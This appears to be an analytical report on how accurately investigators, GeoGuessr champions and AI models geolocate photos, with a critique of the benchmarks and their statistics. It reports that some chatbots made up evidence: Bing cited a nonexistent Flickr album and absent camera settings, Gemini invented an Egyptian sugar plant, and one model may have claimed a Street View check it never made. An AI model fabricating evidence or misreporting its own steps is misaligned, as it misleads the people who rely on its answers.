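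A tally of corrections would miss any errors that nobody noticed, so it would not give an error rate. Suppose an organisation has published 1,000 locations and corrected five. Its error rate is about 1% if people notice half of its errors, but about 10% if they notice only one in twenty. An organisation that carefully re-examines its old work will also issue more corrections than one that never does, and would therefore seem less accurate.

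### Why published cases give no success rate

Published geolocations look extremely reliable, partly because most abandoned searches are never made public. Amnesty did write about the container in Viet Nam that it could not locate, but this is an exception. Counting only finished cases can't show what share of photos investigators can locate, and it shows how reliable their answers are only if someone has checked them.

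The photos that investigators finish are also easier than the ones they receive. The 2013 experiment gives a rare look at unfiltered material. When the researchers inspected 150 randomly chosen Flickr videos, they judged that the sound and picture contained enough information for an accurate guess in only 8% of them. Another 10% held rough hints that might lead to a city or country. An analyst who located exactly the 8% and declined the rest would have a spotless published record and a coverage of 8%. (Holiday videos are different from conflict footage, so the percentages would not carry over.)

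The footage that reaches investigators is already a selective sample. According to CIR, its Afghan team gets material steadily from Kabul but far less from rural provinces, where few people have internet access. In Sudan, where people are afraid to post, investigators rely heavily on footage from the two warring forces. An accuracy figure from Kabul, which has many distinctive buildings and plentiful imagery, might be much too high for a village in a rarely filmed province.

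One way for investigators to avoid picking easy cases is to try to locate every item in a set that someone else chose. Bellingcat did this in 2015 with the videos that Russia's defence ministry published of its airstrikes in Syria. Kyiv Post's *What Russia’s own videos and maps reveal about who they are bombing* (2015) carried Bellingcat's statement that it had geolocated and verified every strike on the ministry's YouTube channel as of 25 October. However, the videos were filmed from above, which makes them easier to compare with satellite imagery than a photo taken in the street. The reliability of the locations also rests on Bellingcat's own verification.

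Investigators' accuracy is hard to measure because they work on images whose true location nobody has recorded. They usually check an answer by having another investigator match the landmarks again. This catches slips, but it can't catch an error that both people make for the same reason, such as trusting the same outdated satellite image.

As a hypothetical example, suppose misleading reference imagery sends two analysts to the same wrong place in 2% of cases, and each otherwise makes an unrelated mistake 3% of the time. They will agree on about 94% of the photos. Nearly all of the unrelated mistakes will show up as disagreements, because they will rarely put both analysts in the same wrong place. But about 2% of the locations they agree on will be wrong, and further matching against the same imagery won't reveal those errors. Finding them requires other evidence, such as the GPS record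 in the original file or the account of the person who took the photo.

Figures on how often investigators agree would still be useful, and some teams must already have them. Benjamin Decker, one of the GroundTruth experts, said that he and his colleagues worked separately to locate an Instagram video of an Islamic State fighter. They didn't discuss their hypotheses until everyone had finished, because talking could have biased them. Several experts in the study hid the crowd's colours for the same reason. Nobody appears to have published how often such blind attempts agree, and the two teams at Mahibere Dego provide only one comparison. Accuracy figures for trained students, such as Amnesty's volunteers, don't seem to be public either.

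### What a re-check could establish

Volunteer conflict maps would be a good place to start measuring investigators' accuracy. Geoconfirmed, which describes its main aim as providing "a scientific layer of geolocation data", has volunteers who publish the evidence for each location, so outsiders could audit a sample. No outside audit of Geoconfirmed or a similar map appears to exist.

Some specialists doubt that error rates suit digital evidence. In *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* (2018), the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) acknowledges that practitioners trust their methods but often struggle to justify that trust scientifically. Some forensic disciplines can report how often examiners are wrong about whether two samples come from the same source. The group argues that many processes in digital forensics are fundamentally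 different, and it recommends analyzing where errors arise and how to reduce them.

This objection seems weaker for geolocation than for much of digital forensics. An investigator who matches landmarks is deciding whether a photo and a satellite image show the same place, and other disciplines report error rates for similar comparisons of two samples. The difficulty varies enormously between a city square and a bare hillside, which is a reason to report separate error rates for different kinds of scene.

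The number of re-checks needed is larger than intuition suggests. Suppose an auditor draws 100 published locations at random, checks each against independent evidence and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 100 correct locations in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power of 100. The highest error rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

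If an auditor finds no errors in 100 re-checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the auditor finds one error, the upper limit rises to 4.7%. If the auditor finds none but would overlook half of any errors present, the limit is about 6%.

The sample must also be random. Critics have already examined an organisation's best-known cases most closely, so re-checking a hundred of them would provide little evidence about the rest.

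An auditor would need 299 re-checks without an error to show an error rate below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to show one below 0.1%. At four hours each, the time given for the satellite search in the Austrian example, 299 re-checks would take one person about 30 working weeks.

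## Game players as the human baseline

GeoGuessr measures how far off each person's answers were, a figure that investigators' organisations do not publish. The game sorts competitors into divisions by their results, so researchers can collect hundreds of scores from players of known strength. It had 65 million players by 2023, according to *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023). Other experiments use the same format. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (2024), for example, gave 60 participants two minutes per scene in an open-source version of the game. Test designers also take pictures from GeoGuessr. According to Epoch AI, the images in GeoBench come from five maps made by the GeoGuessr community, one of which consists of ordinary uploaded photos.

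Players are also easier to recruit. In a Georgia Tech lecture, the computer scientist James Hays calls open-source investigators "one set of experts". But to compare people with models, his group recruited three top GeoGuessr players who were students at the university (Georgia Tech, 2026).

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on who plays. The best players are typically within 200 km, but the human benchmark on the Street View images in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* had a mean error of 5,633 km, about the distance from London to New York. A few wild guesses can inflate a mean, but a model could beat that figure just by usually getting the continent right.

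Early matches between models and strong players were too short to be conclusive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 played five rounds against Sam Patterson, a player just below the top division. Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that Patterson made the better guess in three rounds, but o3 won narrowly on points because its guesses in the other two were so close to the correct locations.

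### The duels behind the usual figures

The human scores that Anthropic used come from a much larger experiment. Haas and colleagues built PIGEON, a specialised image model trained on 100,000 GeoGuessr locations, and entered it in 458 duels against players who didn't know they were facing a program. In each round of a duel, two players see the same location and try to guess closer to it than their opponent. The median error was 151 km for players in the Champion Division (the top 0.01%), 174 km in the Master Division and 1,714 km in the Gold Division. PIGEON did better than the Champion players and won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals.

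These medians probably understate how accurate the players can be. Once one player has guessed, the other may have only 15 seconds left, so a fast program can rush its opponents. The rounds also get harder as a match goes on, which is why PIGEON's error was higher in the duels than on a separate set of 5,000 Street View locations, where its median was 44 km. Close matches presumably last longer, in which case the Champion players faced more of the hardest rounds than the Gold players did. A champion with more time and a normal mix of locations would probably have a median error below 151 km, but we can't tell from the duels how far below.

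Beating the champions also required little precision. On the 5,000 separate locations, PIGEON's guess was within 25 km for 40% but within 1 km for only 5%. If outscoring top GeoGuessr players makes a system superhuman at geolocation, a system with this level of precision was already superhuman in 2023.

### Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic tested its models on 6,000 photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. It used photos with precise location tags, balanced them across continents and removed images that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. Each model saw one photo at a time, without metadata, and could not use image search or other tools. Anthropic also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model (one that anyone can download).

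| | What they saw | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion Division players | Street View duels | 151 km | – |
| Master Division players | Street View duels | 174 km | – |
| Gold Division players | Street View duels | 1,714 km | – |
| Mythos Preview | One Flickr photo | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | One Flickr photo | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | One Flickr photo | 181 km | 18.0% |
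| Sonnet 5 | One Flickr photo | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | One Flickr photo | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic concluded that the best models were approaching superhuman ability at geolocating outdoor photos, and Postma and Ramalho ran their own test of that claim in October. Anthropic acknowledges that no human attempted the 6,000 photos, and that the players saw Street View instead of social-media pictures and could look around and move through the scene. Its accompanying chart, *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, nevertheless shows the players' medians as reference lines across the models' scores, which makes the two tests look more alike than they were.

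Some of the differences helped the players. When Haas and colleagues gave a version of their model one image instead of four covering the full circle, its median error rose from 61 to 131 km. People would probably also do worse with a single frame. GeoGuessr's mode in which players can't move, pan or zoom would test this, and the 2025 final included it, according to *GeoGuessr World Cup 2025 Shatters Viewership and Prize Pool Records*. But the players in the PIGEON duels could move, so their medians don't measure how well people do in that mode.

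The choice of photos probably favoured the models, at least on the share of guesses within 1 km. Haas and colleagues trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, on photos from Flickr and Wikipedia. Its median errors were fairly similar on two sets of Flickr photos (383 and 333 km) and a set of Street View images (415 km), but it placed more than 10% of the Flickr photos within 1 km and only 0.7% of the Street View images.

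A likely reason is that people photograph the same places repeatedly. Between 58% and 77% of the locations in the older test sets were within 100 metres of a photo in the main training collection, compared with 8% of the Street View locations. Mythos Preview's 23.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it could place an arbitrary street within a kilometre. Anthropic got similar results with photos newer than the models' training data, so the models were probably not just relying on memorized pictures, but new photos of frequently photographed places, such as the Trevi Fountain, are still easy to place.

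The same pattern appears in other large vision-language models. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 of them on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social-media posts.

It is harder to say how the players would have done on Anthropic's photos. Much of what they know about roadside poles would be useless for a picture of a beach or a festival, but they would recognise famous sights like anyone else. A champion could test this in five hours by spending a minute on each of 300 of the photos.

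The ban on tools also makes the test partly one of memory. Anthropic attributes the improvement from Opus 5 to the Mythos models to better world knowledge and vision, and gives the example of a pub called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 focused on a better-known Stags Head in New Zealand before answering Melbourne and Wellington. An investigator would search for the name and compare photos of the results, so the advantage of knowing the pub from memory would be much smaller in practice.

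### Champions and models on the same scenes

Talreja and colleagues compared people and models more directly in GeoRC, the benchmark of written explanations described earlier. Two of their experts, Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam, play in the Champion Division, and the third, Radu Casapu, won the 2025 world championship. (The paper calls Casapu the reigning champion, but a player known as Debre took the title in September 2026, as Catil (2026), in *Geoguessr-Weltmeisterschaft in Berlin*, reports.)

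The 500 scenes came from 100 GeoGuessr challenges on popular world maps. All three experts explained their answers for the same 150 scenes and split the other 350 among themselves, producing the 800 explanations. The researchers told each model to act as a professional player, guess the country and city, and list its evidence.

To score an explanation, a small language model compared each piece of evidence with everything on the expert's list. Precision, *P*, is how well the expert's list supports the model's points on average, and recall, *R*, is how well the model's list covers the expert's. The final score combines them:

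$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a model gives four pieces of evidence. The expert's list supports two of them, and the model's list covers three of the expert's five. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.6 and the score is about 0.55, or 55 out of 100.

| | Right country | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 90%, 97%, 97% | 55 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 50 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% | 52 | 38 |
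| GPT-5 | 88% | 50 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 48 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 46 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (best of four small open models) | 69% | 24 | 48 |

The best model named the right country about as often as Santanam, who scored 90%, but less often than the other two experts. Casapu's lead of six percentage points over Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large to be chance if the scenes were equally hard. They may not have been, because the experts seem to have been scored on the 150 shared scenes and the models on all 500. The experts' percentages match 145, 135 and 146 right answers out of 150, while the models' match whole numbers of answers out of 500. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have. In one scene in Argentina, the expert used the angles of a ridge and a road to suggest a particular provincial route, a basic form of landmark matching that the models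 couldn't try because they had no map.

GPT-4.1 had the highest overall score for explanations but the lowest country accuracy of the five large models, so naming the right place and giving an expert's reasons are evidently separate skills. The five models trailed the experts by 3 to 9 points on precision and by 18 to 27 points on recall, so they lost marks mostly by missing things the experts had noticed. In Talreja and colleagues' examples, the models overlooked distant snow poles, dashed road markings and the striped ends of a bridge, all of which take up few pixels. The researchers suspect that models lose such details when they shrink the image before processing it.

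The models also invented evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a factory on the horizon as a particular sugar plant in Egypt, but the picture came from India. The scoring is poorly suited to catching this because the judge compares texts and never sees the picture. Talreja and colleagues tried a judge that could see it, but its scores agreed less with human graders' scores. According to Georgia Tech, Hays suspects that the models recognise the place first and then look for features to justify the answer.

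Differences in style may explain some of the gap in explanations. The experts followed a shared list of guidelines on what to mention and how to phrase it, while each model received one short prompt.

Talreja and colleagues conclude that "humans still reign supreme" at finding locations, although they call the difference small and say it probably depends on how the test is set up. They suggest that people and machines might do best working together. Casapu told Georgia Tech in July 2026 that perhaps only a handful of human players could still outperform some of the top models, and that soon there might be none.

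That conclusion applies to the nine older models GeoRC tested. The newest, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025. The December 2026 version of the paper covers the same nine, and no results for the Mythos models, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 appear to be public. The Mythos models did much better than Opus 5 on Flickr photos, so a current model might well match Casapu's 97%. GeoRC therefore neither contradicts nor supports Anthropic's claim.

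### What the game rewards

Players in the world championship have about 60 seconds to identify a location, according to Catil, so they rely mainly on recognition. Casapu starts with roads and electricity poles, which tend to look the same throughout a country, and then uses vegetation and buildings to narrow the region. In an example from Georgia Tech, a white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus pointed to northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so the answer was Galicia.

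This geographical expertise would help an investigator who had no idea which country a video came from. But investigators usually know the region already, so they begin with roughly what Casapu's reasoning would tell them.

Some of the players' knowledge applies only to Street View. Talreja and colleagues had a language model sort the experts' evidence into categories. Infrastructure came up 941 times and vegetation 797. Clues about Street View itself, such as the camera car, the image quality and which places Google has covered, came up 308 times, more often than written language, at 218. A phone video has none of these Street View clues. Knowing Google's coverage could even mislead an investigator. A player can safely rule out a country that Google has never photographed, but a video of an attack may well come from one.

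Top players sometimes find the exact spot, but they earn almost no extra points for it. In the 2025 final, Casapu came within 113 metres of a location on the coast of Uruguay, according to the magazine of the online retailer Galaxus. Under the reconstructed scoring formula, that guess earns only about 16 more points out of 5,000 than one 5 km away.

Win rates also depend on the opponents, so a high one mainly shows that their guesses were usually further from the true location. *Mission* reports that ETHAN, a system that has a large vision-language model reason step by step, won 85.4% of its GeoGuessr games and placed 28.7% of photos within 1 km.

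Players also never have to prove an answer, and they only lose points by declining to give one. They can still judge how precisely the evidence locates a photo. The GeoRC guidelines required the experts to end each explanation by stating how precise the answer could be, whether a city, a country or a group of countries. An investigator would consider that one of the most important parts of the answer, but the human graders had instructions to ignore the conclusions.

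### How far "approaching superhuman" follows

The claim is probably right if it means that the best models, without tools, can locate an ordinary outdoor photo more accurately than almost anyone could in a minute. The gap between Mythos Preview's 37 km and the Gold players' 1,714 km is far too wide for differences between the tests to explain. The comparison with champions is less certain. Mythos Preview had only a single frame and its median error was a quarter of theirs, but the champions were playing against the clock, in rounds that got harder, and on a different kind of picture. Models still seem more likely than not to be ahead, especially since a specialised program beat such players in 2023.

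The claim is much less informative about precision. Even the best model missed by more than a kilometre on 76% of the photos. The ranking of models also changes with the threshold. Kimi K3's median error was twice that of Opus 5, but it placed nearly as many photos within 1 km (16.7% compared with 18.0%).

The evidence also doesn't show that models are better than investigators at investigative work. A circle with a radius of 37 km covers about 4,300 square kilometres, more than 100 times the largest area that any expert in the GroundTruth experiment had to search. When Mythos Preview's guess was within a kilometre, it narrowed the search to about 3 square kilometres, but most of those experts started with an area about that size or smaller. Anthropic's test ended with the guess, so it doesn't show whether a model could have completed the search.

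## Models tested by investigators and fact-checkers

Investigators and fact-checkers have also tested models, mostly on photos from their own phones. Their tests are far smaller than Anthropic's, but they cover ordinary products, some of which can search the web, and the testers know what makes an answer usable.

### Bellingcat's tests from 2023 to 2025

When Bellingcat first tested chatbots in 2023, most of them couldn't read images. GIJN's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* describes tests of two that could, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, on some easy Canadian photos. Bing mistook Edmonton's city hall for a bridge on the other side of downtown. Both chatbots named the building only after the tester pointed out its pyramid-shaped roof. Neither could recognise the logo of a large bank.

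For its best answer, Bing was given a photo of a junction in Ottawa, along with the city and the date, and returned coordinates about 210 metres from the junction. That would earn 4,999 of 5,000 points under GeoGuessr's rule. But the answer was in some ways Bing's most worrying, because it cited a Flickr album that doesn't exist, a sign for Parliament Hill that isn't in the photo, and camera settings from a file that contained none. Because the prompt included the city, a guess at almost any central landmark would also have been close.

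By April 2025 the models had "improved dramatically", Higgins said in the comment Willison quotes. That June, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photos, for a total of 500 tests. The photos came from every continent and ranged from cities to remote countryside, some with signs or distinctive buildings and some without. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. Bellingcat also ran the photos through Google Lens, a reverse image search that investigators already used, to see whether the models added anything to it. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Lens, and the rest of the 20 models did worse.

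Bellingcat repeated the test in August 2025 with 24 models, as GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports. Bellingcat dropped five photos because it had published them in its June article. Google AI Mode, a version of Google's search engine that runs on Gemini 2.5, came first. GPT-5 did clearly worse than o4-mini-high. Given a photo of a city street, o4-mini-high named the street, while GPT-5's "Thinking" mode gave the wrong country.

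One of the photos showed a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Only Google AI Mode named Noordwijk. Most of the older models recognised the Dutch coast but not the town, and many chose Scheveningen, a resort about 17 km away that also has a Ferris wheel. GeoGuessr would give that answer about 4,940 points, but an investigator would reject it fairly quickly because Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, a detail those models missed.

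Bellingcat scored the 2025 answers from 0 to 10. A correct neighbourhood, trail or landmark could earn full marks, and 0 meant the model made no attempt. This scale suits investigators better than country accuracy does, but a neighbourhood is still much too large for their work. The scale also seems to mark a model lower for declining to answer than for answering wrongly.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed the option to select o4-mini-high, so researchers lost access to the winner of the June test within about two months. Test results apply only to the version tested, and GIJN warns that later versions may be no better at geolocation, or even worse.

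### Fifty-two harder photos

For the October 2026 test, Postma and Ramalho collected 52 photos that nobody had published online, many of them harder than the earlier ones. They asked for one set of coordinates per photo. They tested models from the Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and Kimi families. They also tested GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and GeoCLIP, a specialised model that matches images to coordinates without generating text.

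Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within 1 km, and the leading ones placed more than half within 25 km. None came close to finding the exact spot consistently. A model that answers for every photo and places 10 within 1 km has 100% coverage and 19% reliability at that threshold.

Few systems declined to answer. GeoSeer's fast version refused four photos as "not suitable for geolocation", which could mean that it judged the evidence too weak or that a filter rejected the images. Kimi K2.6 failed to give coordinates for one. Yet even a model that placed 27 photos within 25 km of the correct location would have missed by more than that on the other 25. Because Bellingcat asked for coordinates, the test doesn't show whether the models could have identified the photos they were likely to get wrong.

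Bellingcat does not appear to have asked any investigator to locate the same 52 photos, so its test can't provide the human baseline that Anthropic's lacked. Postma and Ramalho write that the best models narrowed down locations faster than a human could "under specific conditions". This is plausible, since investigators can spend days on one image, but it seems to be based on experience rather than a measured comparison.

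With 52 photos, the results are also fairly imprecise. If a model places 10 of them within 1 km, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar photos runs from about 10% to about a third. Small differences in rank mean little. Suppose one model places 14 photos within 1 km, including all 10 that another model places. When two equally good models differ on four photos, there is about a 12% chance that the same model places all four. If they differ on six, the chance that the same model places all six is about 3%, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

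The rounds are hard to compare because Bellingcat changed the photos, the request and the scoring between 2025 and 2026. The models have almost certainly improved, but the scores don't show by how much, and the harder photos would tend to hide some of the improvement. GeoCLIP could help in future rounds because developers can keep running the same copy, so its score would show whether a new set of photos was harder than the last. Google Lens is less suitable because Google can update it at any time.

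Postma and Ramalho also mention tools and instructions for AI agents that Bellingcat is developing internally. Preliminary tests suggest that these make general-purpose agents better at geolocation.

### What a logarithmic score changes

The two 2026 tests by investigators and fact-checkers both use the reconstructed GeoGuessr rule. Bellingcat's additional measure, the Mean Log Score, runs from 0 to 100, and every tenfold reduction in distance is worth the same number of points. A score with those properties has roughly this form:

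$$L(d) = 100 \times \frac{\log(d_{\text{far}}/d)}{\log(d_{\text{far}}/d_{\text{near}})}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the guess and the true location. A guess scores 0 if *d* is at least *d*<sub>far</sub> and 100 if *d* is at most *d*<sub>near</sub>. A model's score is its average over all photos. For illustration, the table sets *d*<sub>far</sub> to 20,000 km, about the greatest distance possible on Earth, and *d*<sub>near</sub> to 10 metres. Bellingcat may use different limits.

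| Distance from true location | GeoGuessr points | Illustrative log score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 1,308 | 16 |
| 500 km | 3,576 | 25 |
| 50 km | 4,835 | 41 |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 57 |
| 500 m | 4,998 | 73 |
| 50 m | 5,000 | 89 |

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. If one model misses by 500 metres on half of the photos and by 2,000 km on the other half, and a second model always misses by 50 km, the second earns more GeoGuessr points (4,835 to 3,153), but the first has the higher log score (44 to 41).

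Investigators would usually prefer the first model because they can check a 500-metre lead in minutes. A 50 km error leaves them nearly 8,000 square kilometres to search, which is no help if they already know the region. But the first model's answers are wildly wrong half the time, and neither score measures whether investigators could tell from an answer that it might be wrong.

The log score still rewards progress that investigators may not need. Cutting an error from 500 km to 50 km raises the score as much as cutting it from 500 metres to 50 metres, even if everybody already knows the photo comes from Kharkiv. The score also needs a lower limit, because a phone's GPS record is often several metres off, and a test that relies on it can't fairly distinguish a 2-metre error from a 5-metre one.

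### The Paper's ten photos

The Paper (澎湃新闻) ran its test in November 2026 on ten photos from colleagues' phones. The photos came from ten countries, including Sweden, Egypt, Kenya, Chile and the Gambia, and showed city streets and natural scenery. The fact-checkers removed the GPS data, kept it to check the answers, and gave every system the same prompt once.

They mostly used systems that ordinary readers could get for free: ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3, the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek, and GeoSeer. The sixth system was Geo-Sleuth, an open-source geolocation tool, which they ran with GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3's result is weak evidence about Gemini 4 Argon, which was among the best in Bellingcat's test.

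ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and Geo-Sleuth 0.63 km. Each placed six photos within 1 km and seven within 25 km. Yet GeoSeer and Doubao came first and second on GeoGuessr points, the same reversal as in the invented example above. They were typically less precise but made fewer very large errors.

The Paper compares ChatGPT's median error of 0.39 km with the 151 km for GeoGuessr's Champion Division players in duels. This comparison has the same problems as Anthropic's. The median is also very uncertain because it comes from only ten photos. Its 95% confidence interval runs from ChatGPT's second-smallest error to its second-largest, which was more than 25 km. On another ten photos from similar albums, ChatGPT's median could easily be dozens of kilometres.

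Among the weaker systems, DeepSeek had a median error of 420 km and Gemini 259 km, although each placed half of its photos within 25 km. With ten photos, the median is normally the average of the fifth and sixth smallest errors. DeepSeek's fifth was at most 25 km, so its sixth must have been more than 800 km, and none of its errors was close to 420 km. The Paper warns that a single run on ten photos may reflect chance and shouldn't settle which model is better.

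The systems also worked differently. For a seaside photo from southern Chile, ChatGPT noticed the pier and found a 2023 Chilean government decree that mentions a pier, promenade, green space and boathouses in the bay of Porvenir. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, moist winds cross mountains. The Paper notes that fact-checkers combine both approaches. Searching is faster when a photo contains something built, but if the first candidate is wrong, further searches can easily turn up more apparent support for it. The decree is a good lead but carries this risk, because it shows only that Porvenir has the right sort of facilities. Many other bays may have them too, and someone would still have to match the pier in the photo to the one in Porvenir.

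### A tool that copies the investigators' steps

Geo-Sleuth follows investigators' procedure more closely than a general chatbot does. According to its developer, as summarised by The Paper, it first reads the file's metadata and any text in the picture and runs a reverse image search. It uses the results to list candidate places, which a program ranks by how well the clues support them.

The system then runs two analyses in parallel. One estimates where the photographer could have stood, using map data and the sun's direction, shadows, skyline, terrain, road layout and camera angle. The other compares the photo with satellite images and with street-level imagery from Google and the Chinese company Baidu, using CLIP, a model that can measure how similar two images are, and other matching software. The language model examines only the few candidate locations that remain. The final report gives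 coordinates, an error radius, supporting images and a confidence rating.

On these ten photos, Geo-Sleuth was slightly less accurate than ChatGPT. The paper suggests that Geo-Sleuth depends heavily on reference imagery, which helps little in landscapes that look alike. But ChatGPT was running the newer GPT-6, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Geo-Sleuth's workflow from that of its underlying model. The test also disabled much of Geo-Sleuth's first stage, because the fact-checkers had stripped the location data and a reverse image search is unlikely to find a private photo. The search may still find other pictures of the same place.

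Distance is probably the wrong thing to compare. An error radius and a marked reference image give a fact-checker more to test than bare coordinates do. A more useful figure would be how often the true location fell inside Geo-Sleuth's stated radius, especially for answers given with high confidence. The Paper does not appear to have reported this figure, and ten photos would be too few to establish it.

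### Photos that people and models find hard

Before the test, the fact-checkers rated each photo's difficulty from 1 to 10, based on how much useful information they could see in it. They gave a 1 to a Los Angeles street scene beside the Hall of Justice, with a clear bus-stop sign, and a 10 to a photo of a road near Lake Turkana in Kenya with almost no clues. They then ranked the photos by the total points all six systems earned.

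The easiest photo for the systems was a Spanish one that the fact-checkers had rated 5. The systems scored 29,997 of a possible 30,000 points on it, an average error of about 140 metres. The Los Angeles photo ranked only seventh, largely because Gemini placed it in Japan.

That one mistake would have lost the system nearly 5,000 points, so the ranking may overstate how hard the photo was for the other five systems. Even so, a fact-checker who read the bus stop would be unlikely to make it. If models' worst errors fall on photos that look easy to people, an investigator can't use how hard a photo looks to decide which answers to check. The disagreement also affects test design, because photos that experts grade as "hard" may not be hard for the models being tested.

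### A larger private set

*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, written by Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues for an Italian cybersecurity conference in February 2026, tests nine models on 100 "closed-world" photos, meaning photos that have never been online. The researchers collected them from their own albums and those of people they knew, and avoided famous views. The photos were taken in 13 European countries and Mexico. The models were five versions of Gemini, two of Meta's LLaMA, and one each of Qwen and Gemma.

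| Model, asked only for the location | Right country | Within 50 km | "Exact position" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 78% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 83% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 73% | 51% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 71% | 39% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 51% | 39% | 22% |

"Exact position" means naming the right city or place, so a model could succeed by answering "Copenhagen". The 66% therefore can't be compared with Bellingcat's count of answers within 1 km, which is a stricter measure.

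The percentages also suggest that the results don't cover all 100 photos. All 108 percentages in the study's results tables match a whole number of photos out of 41 (if 58.5 is rounded down to 58), whereas scores out of 100 could be any whole percentage. If the models were scored on 41 photos, Gemini 3 Pro's 66% means it got 27 right, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 50% to 80%. With 100 photos, the interval would be 56% to 75%.

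The smaller number matters most for Di Gisi and colleagues' conclusions about prompts. They asked each question in four ways and found that models often did worse when they had to write out their reasoning, but that adding "Let's think step by step" and asking for only the answer helped some of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved one fewer of the 41 photos when it wrote out its reasoning, and five more with the step-by-step, answer-only prompt. Even if the gain came from five photos that only the better prompt solved, two equally good prompts would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time. But the gap between the large Gemini models and the small open ones is far too wide to be chance.

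The individual answers are at least as informative as the totals. One photo shows the harbour at Marzamemi, in Sicily. Under one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it in Tyre, Lebanon, citing the palm trees, arched building and warm light. Under another, it chose a beach on Crete after mistaking a red building on an islet for a Greek chapel and misreading a boat's registration number. Gemini gave several pieces of evidence for each answer, most of which would fit much of the Mediterranean. An investigator who asked twice would at least have learned that the model's answer could change. Two matching answers would be weaker evidence than they seem, because the same model can repeat a mistake.

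The same model correctly located a street in Copenhagen. Di Gisi and colleagues say it cross-checked its clues against maps and Street View, but it may have described a Street View check without making one, much as Copilot did with the earthquake photo from Myanmar. The prompt required the model to alternate between a "Thought" and an "Action", but defined an action as stating an inference, and the study's methods include no mention of map tools.

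### Why unpublished photos matter

A model may locate a published photo without working out the location from the picture, either because it saw the photo with its caption during training or because it finds a copy through a web search. The Tow Center used news photos, so its test mainly measured whether chatbots could find a known image. GeoSeer advertises that it places 67% of photos within 1 km on IM2GPS3k, a public set of Flickr photos that researchers have used for years. The Paper repeats the figure as the company's own claim. Because the test set is public, the figure is a weak basis for predicting results on private photos.

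Di Gisi and colleagues write that their design, which uses private photos, eliminates the risk of memorization, but a model could still have memorized a place from other photos of it. They describe how Gemini located a private photo from the Mexican island of Holbox partly by recognizing wooden posts that people often photograph from the same spot. A stricter test would also report how far each location is from the nearest geotagged photo online, and give separate results for places that few people have photographed.

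Private photos also stop being fully private once testers upload them. Bellingcat removed five photos from its August 2025 test because it had published them, but it had already sent the other 20 to the companies whose models it was testing. Some of those companies may train on uploads, depending on the account settings. Using new photos in October 2026 avoided this problem.

Using unpublished photos also has a drawback, because it makes the tests harder than real investigations in one respect. Investigators usually find their material on social media, where they can search for earlier copies, look at the uploader's other posts and read the comments. A model given one unpublished photo has none of this information.

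### Holiday photos and conflict footage

In most other respects the tests are probably easier than real investigations. People on holiday tend to take sharp pictures in daylight of places they find attractive. Footage of an attack may be a compressed video of smoke and people running, filmed at night in a street that has no street-level imagery and no longer matches the satellite image. Staff albums also cover only places where the staff travel. The road near Lake Turkana is perhaps the test location that most resembles the places investigators find hardest.

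Nobody in these tests was trying to deceive the models, either. The holiday photos came with no claims about where they were taken, so the models never had to reject a false one. The success rates on them are best read as estimates of how well models find leads in clear, genuine photos of places people chose to visit.

Such photos are the right material for studying privacy risks. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) presents tests from a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute and involving researchers from the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology. It warns that models can locate "any given photo" with striking speed and accuracy, even without GPS data. The risks it lists include covert surveillance, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and discriminatory policing.

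"Any given photo" overstates Bellingcat's results, since even the best models may have missed by more than 25 km on nearly half of the photos. But the warning doesn't require models to locate every photo, because a stalker who already knows which city someone lives in may need only one good lead, which they can check in person. Models can therefore be accurate enough to endanger people in photos but far too unreliable to prove where those photos were taken.

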